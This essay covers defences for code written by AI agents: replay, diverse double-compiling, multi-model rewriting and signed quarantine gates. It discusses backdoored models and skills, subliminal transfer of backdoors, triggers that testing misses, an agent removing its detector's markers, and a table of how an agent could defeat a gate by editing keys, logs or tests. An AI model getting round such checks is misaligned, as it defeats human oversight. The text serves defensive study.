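Replay also has a shared-tool problem. If an attacker controls the server that runs the model and adds a line to its replies, the server may add the same line during replay. An auditor needs to run a separate copy of the weights, which is possible if the model is open. With a closed model, usually only the provider can do the replay, so customers have to trust the provider to check its own work.

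When an exact replay isn't possible, the auditor can use a looser test, which is to run the saved reply through the model and check the probability of each token. Suppose the agent ran at temperature zero and someone later changed a setting in its code from "True" to "False" to switch off a security check. If the model had given "False" a probability of 1%, rounding could hardly explain why it appears in the reply. At higher temperatures, the model sometimes picks unlikely tokens, so a single one would prove much less.

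A cryptographic proof could remove the need to repeat the build. In a paper covered by Reproducible Builds, Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus ran a compiler inside a program that produces both the executable and a proof that the named compiler made it from the named source. Anyone can check the proof without setting up the same environment. As with matching bytes, a subverted compiler could still produce a subverted program with a valid proof. Extending this to a large model would be difficult because of the amount of arithmetic involved.

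### When the model is no longer available

Replaying a build fails if an input is missing, even when the instructions are perfect. Reproducible Builds reports on a study of 18,904 Android app versions that F-Droid, a distributor of open-source apps, had already confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% could still be built, and missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. Of the apps that did build, 94% were still identical, so about 78% of the total passed both steps.

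A hosted model is a dependency that users can't copy, so once its provider withdraws it, they can no longer replay anything it wrote. The provider might also update the model without changing its name, and a replay would then fail even though nobody had tampered with the code. Monperrus warns that a third party controls when the weights change.

This makes one of his suggestions risky. He proposes that teams keep the specification under version control and treat the generated code as a build product they can recreate when needed. But if a team discards the code its reviewers approved and generates it again, the new code may differ, and the reviewers' approval no longer applies to what runs.

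It is safer to keep the source code the model wrote and treat it like human-written source. Reviewers approve that exact text, the harness stores its hash, and other people can rebuild any executable from it, even after the model is no longer available. Source files are small, so keeping them takes little storage.

A provenance record may hold only hashes of what the agent read, so the team should also save the full text of the requests, tool results and replies. But once the model is no longer available, these files don't prove that it wrote the code, because anyone who could change both the stored code and the stored reply could make them match. To prevent that, the harness can send a hash of each reply to a log that neither the agent nor its operators can rewrite. A provider could also sign each reply when the model produces it, so customers could check where the text came from without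 running the model again.

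## How does diverse double-compiling expose a subverted compiler?

If an infected compiler builds its own next version, everyone who repeats the build with it gets the same infected bytes. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) breaks this cycle by using a second, independent compiler. The programmer Henry Spencer briefly suggested the idea on a mailing list in 1998. Wheeler worked out the details and first tested the method in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a 2005 conference paper, then extended it in his 2009 dissertation.

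### Compiling twice

Suppose a company has a compiler's executable and what is supposed to be its source code, and wants to know whether they match. Wheeler calls the executable c_A and the source s_A. The company also needs s_P, the source of the "parent", which is the compiler that built c_A. The parent is often just an earlier version. Finally, the company needs an independent compiler, c_T, that can compile s_P. It then takes three steps:

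1. Compile s_P with c_T. The result, stage 1, is a fresh copy of the parent.
2. Compile s_A with stage 1. The result, stage 2, should be a fresh copy of the compiler in use.
3. Compare stage 2 with c_A, byte for byte.

If c(s, x) means the result of compiling source s with compiler x, then:

stage 1 = c(s_P, c_T)

stage 2 = c(s_A, stage 1)

If stage 2 and c_A are identical and certain assumptions hold, c_A matches its source. The company never runs c_A during these steps, so hidden code in c_A can't affect stage 2.

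Many compilers are their own parents, because their developers compile the source once and then use the result to compile the same source again. For these compilers, s_P and s_A are the same. The 2005 paper covered only this case, and the dissertation extends the method to other compilers.

As a control before the test, Wheeler recommends repeating the process that originally built c_A and checking that it produces c_A again. If it doesn't, the company is missing some detail of the build, and DDC would fail for the same reason. The control isn't enough by itself because an infected compiler can pass it.

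### Why the final bytes should match

DDC can work even though two compilers almost never produce the same bytes, an objection several readers raised when Bruce Schneier described the method in his 2006 blog post *Countering "Trusting Trust"*. Stage 1 will normally differ from the parent's original executable because a different compiler built it. But both came from the same source, so they should do the same thing when they run. Since both are compilers, they should compile s_A into the same bytes.

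In the 2005 paper's example, c_A runs on x86 processors and generates x86 code, while c_T generates code for the 68K, an older type of processor. Stage 1 therefore runs only on a 68K machine but still generates x86 code. When stage 1 compiles s_A, it should produce the same x86 file as the original parent did.

A toy example with numbers shows how this exposes an attack. Let 42 stand for the source code of a compiler that is used to compile itself. This compiler puts a 7 in front of whatever it compiles, and the second compiler puts a 3 in front. A clean copy of the first compiler, built by an earlier clean copy, is therefore 742.

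In the clean case, the second compiler turns 42 into 342. The new compiler, 342, differs from 742 but came from the same source, so it also puts a 7 in front of whatever it compiles. It therefore compiles 42 into 742, which matches the file in use.

Suppose the compiler in use is infected, and adds 99 to the end whenever it recognises 42. The 99 stands for the hidden code, so the file in use is 74299. If it compiles its own source, the result is 74299 again, so this check doesn't reveal the attack. The second compiler doesn't add the 99, so it turns 42 into 342. Using 342 to compile 42 then produces 742, which exposes the attack because it doesn't match the 74299 in use.

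| Compiler in use | File in use | Recompiled by itself | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Comparison with the file in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 742 | 742 | 342 | 742 | Match |
| Infected | 74299 | 74299 | 342 | 742 | Mismatch |

The last step needs to use the file people actually run. Schneier's summary instead describes comparing two rebuilt files. One is made by compiling the source twice, starting with the suspect compiler, and the other is made the same way, starting with the second compiler. This comparison detects an attack that copies itself into new compilers, but it would miss one that doesn't. Suppose the file in use is 74255, where 55 adds a backdoor to the login program but not to new compilers. Both rebuilt files would be 742, so they would match, and people would keep using 74255.

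### What the method assumes

Wheeler calls a compiler "trusted" if people have good reason to believe it has no hidden code that would affect this test. It can be slow and full of bugs, and it can even add backdoors to other programs, as long as it compiles this one parent compiler accurately.

The same standard applies to the operating system, the program that compares the files, and the way the testers obtain those files. An infected operating system could present a clean file for inspection and run a different one. To prevent this, Wheeler suggests shutting the system down and reading the file directly from its storage.

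The second compiler also has to accept the parent's source and interpret it as the parent's developers intended, so a Java compiler won't work for a parent written in C. The second compiler only needs to support the language features that the parent's source uses. If the source relies on an unusual extension, testers can add support for it to the second compiler or rewrite the lines that use it by hand. They can also write a simple compiler just for this test, since its speed hardly matters.

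The parent has to be deterministic, meaning it produces the same output every time it compiles s_A. If it makes random choices, testers need a way to fix the seed. The second compiler doesn't have to be deterministic, because only the behaviour of stage 1 matters, not its bytes. Testers also need to use any settings from the original build that affect the output.

Even if the second compiler is trustworthy, it may be too slow or limited for everyday work. If people used it for everything, they would also depend on it alone, with no other compiler to check it, which is the problem they started with.

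### What the three proofs show

Wheeler wrote these assumptions in formal logic, used one program to find three proofs, and had another program check every step.

The first proof shows that if stage 2 and c_A are identical, c_A does exactly what its source, s_A, specifies. The second compiler translates the parent's source accurately, so stage 1 matches that source. Stage 1 then translates s_A accurately, so stage 2 matches s_A. If c_A has the same bytes as stage 2, it must match s_A too.

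That result would be of little use if clean compilers usually failed the test. The second proof shows that a compiler always passes if the parent is deterministic, nobody has tampered with the compilers, and the other assumptions hold. A mismatch therefore means that at least one of these assumptions is false, but doesn't reveal which.

The second proof assumes that the parent compiler's executable matched its source. According to the third proof, this is true if an earlier compiler translated the parent's source accurately.

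A mismatch doesn't prove that a compiler is infected. For example, adding a few unused bytes to the end of a clean compiler would make it fail the test without changing its behavior. The proofs also can't show that their assumptions hold for any real compiler, and in Wheeler's experiments those assumptions often didn't hold at first.

### Testing real compilers

In the 2005 paper, Wheeler first tested DDC on tcc, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard, using the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The control worked, but the DDC result didn't match, and it took Wheeler a lot of work to find the two causes.

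One was a bug in how tcc handled some negative numbers. The copy of tcc built by GCC used three-byte instructions in places where the copy built by tcc used six-byte ones. The instructions did the same thing, so nobody would have noticed a problem by running the programs. The mismatch didn't come from an attack, but DDC was right to report it, because the bug had made tcc's executable differ from what its source specified.

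The other cause was unused space. When tcc stored a certain kind of decimal number, it reserved 12 bytes but set only 10, so the last two varied from build to build. Wheeler changed a few lines of tcc's source to avoid both problems, and the files then matched exactly. He also had to compare one library before the build packed it into an archive, because the archive format records the time.

None of this showed that DDC could catch an attack, so for his dissertation Wheeler tested a clean and a corrupted version of a small Lisp compiler, both of which Wolfgang Goerigk had written for earlier research. The two versions gave identical results for a program that calculates factorials, and both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. But when the corrupted version compiled a short program called login, it changed the program's message from "this is the correct login" to "this is the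 incorrect login".

Wheeler used another Lisp system as the second compiler. The DDC result matched the clean executable and differed from the corrupted one. He then listed the differences, which included code that checked for the login program, an obvious sign of an attack in a compiler. The example was tiny and the attack was undisguised, so a mismatch caused by a real attack could be much harder to understand.

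Wheeler's largest test was on GCC. He had hoped to check the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora's developers hadn't recorded enough detail to rebuild it. Instead, he built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and used Intel's compiler, icc, as the second compiler. He chose that version of GCC, which was already old, partly because icc couldn't compile several newer ones.

GCC stores the name of its build folder in the executable, so Wheeler had to use the same name for both builds. The results still didn't match. He eventually found that the build process copied a support library called libiberty from one stage to the next, although GCC's documentation said that each stage recompiled everything. The finished compiler therefore contained code produced by two different compilers.

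After Wheeler corrected the build process, all seven files that make up the compiler matched, including the 6,247,750-byte main file. This shows that DDC can work on a large compiler, but not that the copies of GCC other people were using were clean, because he tested a copy he had made for the purpose.

Other people have since used DDC on GNU Mes, a small C compiler that helps build the Guix system from its tiny starting program. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, they rebuilt Mes on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same bytes every time. But Wheeler cautions that the three distributions have a lot in common, including the compiler family, the standard C library and the Linux kernel, so an attack on one of these could have affected all three builds.

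### What a match can miss

DDC checks only that an executable matches its source, so it can't detect malicious code written openly in the source. If a compiler's source includes an instruction to add a backdoor, an executable that matches the source will add it too, and the test will pass. Wheeler gives a milder example from 2016, when people discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to a data-collection service to the programs it compiled. DDC typically couldn't detect that, because a mismatch appears only when the executable contains something the source doesn't.

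Someone therefore has to read the source, which an attacker may have written to look innocent. Competitions such as the Underhanded C Contest have shown how well such disguises can work.

Reviewers need to read the parent's source as well. In what Wheeler calls a pop-up attack, someone adds harmful code to the source of one version and removes it from the next. If the company uses the harmful version as the parent, stage 1 will contain the attack and may pass it to stage 2. Stage 2 can then match an infected compiler whose own source is clean. Wheeler recommends running DDC on every release before anyone uses it to compile the next.

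In the GCC test, Wheeler treated the assembler, the linker and several other programs as outside the compiler. Diverse double-compiling can also miss an infection in one of these tools if the tool processes both the compiler in use and stage 2.

The infected strip from the NixOS attack could go undetected by diverse double-compiling. Suppose it adds 88 to the end of every finished program, so that a clean compiler, 742, becomes 74288. If the testers run stage 2 through the same strip, they also get 74288. The two results match, so the comparison misses the infection even though the second compiler was clean.

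To prevent this, they can include strip in the test by treating it as part of the compiler, as Wheeler suggests for any tool people don't trust. They would build a new strip from source with independent tools, without letting the old strip process it, and use the new one for the rest of the test. Stage 2 would then be 742, and the mismatch with 74288 would reveal the infection. An unrelated program that does the same job as strip might not work as well, because it could arrange the finished file differently and cause a mismatch even without an infection.

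In principle, testers could extend diverse double-compiling to all the software on a machine, including the operating system, if they had the source code. Hardware is harder to check this way because two chips have no bytes to compare, and manufacturers often keep the details of their designs secret.

### What if the second compiler is infected too?

Schneier anticipated the objection that checking one compiler with another only moves the problem, so that it is "turtles all the way down". His answer is that DDC fails only if both compilers are infected in exactly the same way. The toy example shows why. In each row below, the compiler under test is infected and the file in use is 74299:

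| Second compiler | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Does DDC reveal the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 342 | 742 | Yes |
| Infected, but attacks only other programs | 342 | 742 | Yes |
| Infected, and adds different self-copying code, 66 | 34266 | 74266 | Yes |
| Infected, and adds the same code, 99 | 34299 | 74299 | No |

To defeat the test, an attacker would need to put matching hidden code into whichever compiler the testers use, and the testers can choose that compiler after the attack. They could write one themselves and keep it secret. They could also repeat the test with several compilers, and the attacker would need to have infected them all.

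Wheeler suggests other ways to make a shared infection less likely. Testers can use a compiler older than the one under test, since its developers could hardly have planned an attack on a program that didn't exist yet. The older compiler should come from protected original media, because an attacker could have altered a copy downloaded later. Testers can also run the test on another type of processor, or change the parent's source without changing what it does. Renaming variables, for example, may disable hidden code that looks for specific text.

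These precautions matter because compilers that look independent may share an ancestor. In Wheeler's test of tcc, GCC was the second compiler, but it had also built the first version of tcc in the chain. If GCC had contained an attack on tcc, both sides of the comparison could have inherited it. Wheeler's test of GCC was stronger in this respect because the second compiler was icc, which Intel develops separately.

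Silva and Pereira (2025) point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* that diverse double-compiling makes an undetected backdoor less likely but can't rule out that both compilers are compromised. Wheeler largely agrees. He writes in his 2005 paper that, unless someone has proved the second compiler sound, passing the test is "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one". That seems fair, since the evidence can be very strong if the compilers have little in common, but nobody can put an exact figure on the remaining risk.

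### Compilers that come with a proof

DDC can confirm that a compiler matches its source even if the source contains bugs. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source specifies. The best-known example is CompCert, which compiles C.

CompCert's proof doesn't protect it from a trusting-trust attack. Silva and Pereira note that its guarantees are worthless if someone has compromised the executable that people run. An infected compiler could add a backdoor while building CompCert from its verified source, and the proof would still be correct.

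CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the ML language, closes much of this gap. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, so their proof covers the compiler's machine code as well as its source. Users still have to trust the theorem prover and its description of how the processor works, and check that the file they run is the one in the proof.

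Silva and Pereira propose checking each compiled program instead of the compiler. Their method turns the source into one number and the compiled program into another, and the numbers should be equal if the compiler hasn't added anything. It gives each type of symbol a code and each position a prime number. For example, if the codes for a, + and b are 4, 3 and 7, the expression a + b becomes:

2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000

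Changing, adding or reordering a symbol gives a different number. Silva and Pereira built a compiler called Charon that works this way for a small part of C. The method requires the compiled program to keep the source's statements in order, so it would probably be hard to use with ordinary compilers, which rearrange code to make it faster. People also have to trust the program that calculates the numbers, although its rules are short.

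DDC works on compilers that people already use, without requiring a proof that they translate programs correctly. Such a proof would take an enormous amount of work for GCC, which is large and changes often. A verified compiler could also serve as the second compiler in DDC. It would need to support only the features used in the parent compiler's source, and if the proof covered its executable, there would be much less reason to worry that it shared the attack.

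## Can a second AI model do the work of the second compiler?

Diverse double-compiling ends by comparing two files byte for byte, but two AI models almost never write the same program. A second model can still help by rewriting a suspect skill from scratch, though the result is weaker evidence than an exact match between compilers.

### Why the bytes won't match

Wheeler gives the example of a short C program that prints 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both executables print 4 because the C language defines what the program means. For the same reason, stage 1 in DDC is expected to give the same output as the original parent compiler.

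An English specification settles much less. If it asks for a skill that runs a project's tests and lists the failures, one model's program might list them alphabetically and another's in the order they occurred, and both would be correct. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, scored the similarity of programs written for the same problem, with 1 meaning identical. C++ programs by different models averaged 0.55, and even programs by the same model averaged only 0.76.

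DDC has a further problem with agents that rebuild themselves, like the one Monperrus made. A second agent would write stage 1 from the specification, and stage 1 would then write stage 2. But stage 1 is only a harness, so it needs a model to write stage 2. If it calls the suspect model, that model can add its backdoor again. If it calls the second model, stage 2 will differ from the original even when nothing is wrong.

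Testers therefore have to compare what the programs do. Engineers have long done something similar with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system uses the answer that most versions give. It works best if the versions fail independently.

### Forty-eight programs from one specification

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programmers at two universities. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents.

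The researchers used the original specification, which describes a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Five harnesses and 23 models produced 69 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. The researchers then ran the 48 programs that passed 200 screening tests on a million random inputs and compared every answer with a reference program's.

If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of inputs on which two or more failed together would be:

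1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁) ≈ 115.36

P₀ is the chance that no program fails on a given input, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. Both are calculated from each program's own failure rate. The actual number was 429, or 3.7 times as many.

Changing the language or the agent didn't prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs had some failures, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

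Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given circle has a radius of 8, the faulty programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

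Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on 387.44 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 130.99. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures.

Those figures make voting look better than it was. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, and without it the average for single programs would be about 173 failures. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and any group with at least two of those must have a perfect record. Such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 perfect ones. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them had two members with the same mistake.

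Nogueira and colleagues found less benefit in a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. The remaining programs solved a problem completely 88% of the time on average, and majority votes of five programs did so 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the gain was only 24% of what independent failures would have allowed.

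No combination of models beat the best single model. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Programs that failed in different ways often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns, but most were based on the same flawed reasoning. The study didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

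### Mistakes are different from backdoors

Nobody planted a backdoor in either experiment. The programs failed together because the same part of a problem was hard for several models, so the failures provide little evidence about whether two models would add the same hidden behaviour.

Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's result doesn't undermine DDC because two compilers might share an ordinary bug but are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying attack by accident. The same should be true of two models. If one adds a secret password to a login program, a second, uncompromised model is unlikely to add the same password.

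Two models could easily share a common insecure habit, such as leaving out the same certificate check, even if nobody had attacked either one. Comparing their programs would then not reveal the omission.

Wheeler's second reason doesn't apply to models. In DDC, the only inputs that matter are the source code of the compiler and its parent, and the test uses exactly those. But a skill might receive almost any input after the comparison, and a backdoor can stay inactive until the skill receives one that the testers never tried.

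### The trigger that testing won't find

Suppose a skill behaves normally unless its input contains one particular 64-bit number. There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, or about 18 quintillion. If testers try a million of them at random, the chance that they hit the trigger is:

1,000,000 ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.000000000000054

That is about 5 in 100 trillion. At a million tests a second, trying every number would take about 585,000 years. By comparison, the geometry mistake affected about one input in 2,400, so a million tests exposed it hundreds of times.

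A shorter trigger could also go undetected. Thompson's password was "codenih". Even if testers knew that it had seven lower-case letters, a million random guesses would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding it.

Adding more models doesn't change this, because every program gives the right answer until someone supplies the trigger. Testers can do better by inspecting the suspect program's code. A trigger usually needs a line of code that runs only when the trigger is present, and standard tools can list the lines that no test has run, so a reviewer can read those first. But ordinary programs also have some untested lines, and an attacker might hide the trigger in a calculation so that it needs no separate line.

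A formal proof can cover every input without running the code on any of them. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) used language models to rewrite 30 C functions from real projects, then used a checking program to confirm that 234 rewritten versions always behave the same way as the originals. The method was meant to guard against compiler bugs, but the same check could compare a suspect function with a new one and might reveal an input on which they differ.

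Proving that two versions are equivalent would be difficult for most skills. The Galápagos functions were small, and the models saw the original code and tried to match it exactly. If a model wrote a new version from an English specification, the proof would probably fail over some harmless difference. If it saw the old code instead, it might copy the backdoor, and the two versions could then be equivalent.

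McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes comparing the text of the programs instead of their behaviour. Several models each write a program, and each program gets a score from the others:

score(cᵢ) = −(1 ÷ (n − 1)) × Σ L(cᵢ, Mⱼ), for every j ≠ i

Here cᵢ is the program written by model i, n is the number of models, and L(cᵢ, Mⱼ) is the average log probability that model j assigns to the program's tokens. A low score means the other models assign the code high probability, so the system picks the program with the lowest score. If one model has added something strange, its program should get a high score.

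Because the score is an average over all tokens, a long program can hide a short backdoor. Suppose ordinary tokens each have a log probability of −0.5 and the ten tokens of a backdoor each have −6. In a 50-token program, the backdoor raises the score from 0.5 to 1.6, which is easy to notice. In a 1,000-token program, it raises the score only to 0.555, and two harmless programs could easily differ by more than that. McDanel acknowledges that the harmful part has to make up a fairly large share of the program, and he reports no experiment. Looking for the few most surprising lines would probably work better, though it would miss a backdoor made of ordinary-looking code.

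### How independent are two models?

A second compiler is useful because the attacker is unlikely to have infected it in the same way. This is harder to assume of a second model, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and sometimes on other models' output. An attacker who planted bad examples in public code might affect both models.

Two models aren't necessarily independent just because they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. No public source describes a direct link between the two models. The paper also reports that more accurate models shared more of their errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures when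 writing code. These findings may both be right, since the tasks are different.

Using a model from another family may also do little for review. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false statement, judging by their internal activity. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

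both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But if each model accepts 20% of false statements, this reduces the share both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because two fairly inaccurate models will often be wrong together by chance. In the actual tests, the share fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the internal activity. The formula also applies to code reviewers, although the statements tested weren't code. It suggests that choosing an accurate reviewer matters at least as much as choosing an unrelated one.

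### Can one model's backdoor reach the other?

The worst case for this method would be a second model that had picked up the first model's backdoor by training on its output. Cloud and colleagues call this kind of transfer subliminal learning. In their owl experiments, traits passed mainly between models built on the same base model, the model that developers start from before further training.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) showed that a backdoor can pass this way too. The researchers trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers, and trained a student with the same base model on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. This training included no names or French, but the student answered in French on 23.5% of questions with female names and on none of the others.

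When the student saw only the numbers the teacher wrote, without the probabilities, it needed 50 times as many lists. Its rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

Different base models seem to give considerable protection. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, and another Qwen model picked up the skill from training on the first one's unrelated answers. Nvidia's Nemotron did not, scoring 9.8% before the same kind of training and 9.5% after it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) did find some transfer between families. After training on a million lists of numbers from a Qwen model that favoured cats, a Llama model named cats as its favourite animal in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student did so in 57% to 80% of answers.

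*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers one explanation, tracing a trait to a direction in the model's internal activity. Parts of that direction are specific to one model, so data that pushes a closely related model towards the trait has much less effect on an unrelated one.

Ordinary text can carry a preference further than numbers can. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes biases that passed between model families such as Gemma and GPT even after researchers filtered out direct mentions. The filtered text probably still contained clues. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one row in 200 in a set of answers by a model that favoured Catholicism. Stricter filtering roughly halved the effect in one of their tests. Code written by a subverted model could contain such clues, or the backdoor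 itself.

Researchers still disagree about how much subliminal learning matters in normal training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues got the same result with 25,800 lists of numbers, but with a million lists, training all the weights did pass on a preference for owls. When they repeated the French backdoor experiment and trained all the weights, the backdoor didn't transfer.

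The second model should at least have a different base model from the suspect one. Wheeler's advice to use an older compiler may also help, because a model released before the suspect one existed can't have learned from its output. The two models could still share an ancestor, though, and an older model will usually write worse code.

### Writing the skill again

A second model is most useful when people already suspect a particular skill. They can have it write a replacement and then decide how much to rely on the old version:

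1. A person writes down what the skill should do, including which files and network addresses it may use. They work from the job it does, not from the old code.
2. The second model writes a new version in a separate harness, without access to the old code or the old skill library.
3. Both versions run on the same inputs in a sandbox that records their answers, the files they open and the addresses they contact.
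4. A person looks into the differences, starting with anything only the old version does.

The second step matters because all six models that Wu and colleagues tested copied harmful code from skills they read. A clean model can easily reproduce a backdoor if someone gives it the infected file as an example.

The third step has to cover more than the answers, because a skill can do its job and still leak passwords. If the old version contacts an unknown address and the new one doesn't, the reviewer knows where to look. Comparing behavior is far more useful than comparing the two texts, which would differ almost everywhere.

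Replacing the old skill can remove a backdoor that nobody has found:

| Problem in the old skill | Comparing the two versions | Using the new version instead |
|---|---|---|
| It sends out passwords on every run | Reveals it, if the sandbox records network traffic | Removes it |
| It waits for a secret 64-bit trigger | Almost certainly misses it | Removes it |
| It has an insecure habit that both models share | Misses it | Keeps it |
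| The specification or the tests require the flaw | Misses it | Keeps it |

The second row assumes that the new model has never learned the same backdoor. Changing models can't help in the last row. For example, Roesner and Kohno's poisoned tests could be passed only by switching off certificate checks, so any model that had to pass them would introduce that flaw.

The new version may also have bugs that had already been fixed in the old one over months of use. People can keep the old version in the sandbox for a while for comparison, without access to real data. If they replace every skill this way, they end up relying on the second model alone, just as people would if they used Wheeler's second compiler for everything.

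The same steps could be used to replace a whole harness, though comparing two harnesses would take much longer because they do many different jobs. The new harness would have to use a different model, since the old model could add the same fault again.

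## What should be checked before self-written code may run again?

Even after a second model has rewritten a skill, someone has to decide whether the new version may run. Wu and colleagues propose that no agent-written skill become available for later tasks until a trusted person or service, called the curator, has signed it.

### Keeping new skills in quarantine

The signed quarantine gate splits the skill library into two parts. The agent can search only the part where the curator has signed every skill. Anything the agent writes goes into the other part, the quarantine. Before the harness returns a skill, it checks the curator's signature and confirms that an append-only log lists the skill as admitted.

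In the branching formula, ρ = c × q × φ, q is the number of retrievals. The quarantine sets q to zero, so ρ is also zero. The counter-prompt lowers c instead, so it works only if the model follows the instruction.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with the gate in place, a later task has only a negligible chance of retrieving one of the agent's harmful copies, whatever the model and however the attacker words the planted skills. An unsigned copy fails the check, and the agent can't forge a signature. A signature taken from an approved skill is valid only for identical content, and the log would still point to the original.

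The proof assumes that the agent can't obtain the signing key, write to the log or trick the curator into signing its work. It also assumes that a stored skill can reach the model only through the search. That last assumption could easily be false in practice, because an agent with ordinary file access might open the quarantine folder directly, and some of the code might remain in its memory notes or in an error message.

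The gate stops copies from spreading, but it doesn't stop the agent from copying a planted skill that the curator signed by mistake. The agent can still do this on every matching task and run each copy before the harness quarantines it. Without the gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of producing harmful tools rose from 41.8% to about 53% when the planted skills stayed in the library and new skills replaced half of the ordinary ones each round. The gate should prevent that rise, but not the original 41.8%. Wu and colleagues report no experiment with the gate, so the only evidence for it is the proof.

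Strictly, the theorem applies only while all the agent's skills stay in quarantine, which means the agent never reuses its own code. A practical system would have the curator review skills and release the good ones. The guarantee would then depend on the share of bad skills that the curator misses, m:

ρ = c × q × φ × m

Qwen3 had the highest predicted ρ, 7.33. A curator who missed fewer than about 14% of bad skills would bring it below 1. The real limit may be higher, because the formula overestimated the spread. But copies of the same code look alike, so a curator who misses one may miss most of them.

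Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the gate limits self-evolution but don't measure by how much. *GDPevo* (2026) gives a rough idea of what an agent could lose. Four agents scored 2.59 to 16.44 percentage points higher on business tasks after evolving with some form of supervision, such as worked examples. But those gains may not have come from stored code, and a curator who released good skills would only delay the benefit.

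### What the agent must not be able to edit

Every system of checks has a root of trust, the component that all the checks rely on and that none of them examines. For a gate like this one, the root of trust includes the signing key, the verifier (the program that checks signatures), the log, the tests and the rule for admitting skills. An agent that could edit any of them could get around the gate:

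| Part of the gate | What the agent could do if it could edit this part |
|---|---|
| Signing key | Replace it with a key of its own and sign its own skills |
| Verifier | Make it accept any signature |
| Log | Add a false approval or delete a rejection |
| Tests | Remove the test that its skill fails |
| Admission rule | Admit skills that nobody has reviewed |

An agent might do this without intending any harm, as perhaps happened when one in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its detector's markers.

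The tests also need protection from outsiders, since an agent can learn to write insecure code from poisoned tests even if it never edits the test files. Roesner and Kohno suggest supplementing any untrusted benchmark with an internal one that rewards properties such as security.

Metere recommends that the harness load its list of trusted signers and lock it before reading any skill, model output or network traffic. He also rules out any setting that turns off the gate or the log, because an operator under pressure might use it.

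*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed agent that edits its own harness. A separate supervisor program handles the operator's stop command before the agent sees it, and the agent can't raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools. When the agent proposes a change, the system fingerprints it before and after the review and cancels it if the fingerprints differ, so the agent can't swap in different code during the review.

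However, the code that runs the review is in the same repository that the agent edits. The owner can block changes to the files that govern the agent, or allow them after review. If the owner allows them, flawed reviewers could approve new review rules that preserve the flaw, just as a flawed compiler can pass its flaw to the next version it compiles. It would be safer to keep the review code on a separate machine that only people can change.

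Ouroboros can also choose the model it runs on. Razzhigaev and colleagues treat this as a configuration change that needs auditing, because a different model might refuse fewer harmful requests.

### How much can people review?

Hope, a copy of Ouroboros that has run since February 2026, made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself in its first 161 days, about nine a day. A person who spent half an hour reviewing each attempt would need nearly five hours a day. Wu and colleagues' agents could write 153 tools in a round, which would take more than 25 hours to review at ten minutes each.

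A panel of AI models reviews Hope's changes instead, and it recently blocked 63.5% of them. But Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many harmful changes the panel missed, and they acknowledge that AI reviewers can share the agent's blind spots.

People may also stop reading approval requests carefully if the requests keep coming. Metere expects this but offers no measurements. His design therefore asks for approval only for irreversible actions. The harness holds reversible actions, such as writing a local file, in a buffer and can cancel them if something goes wrong.

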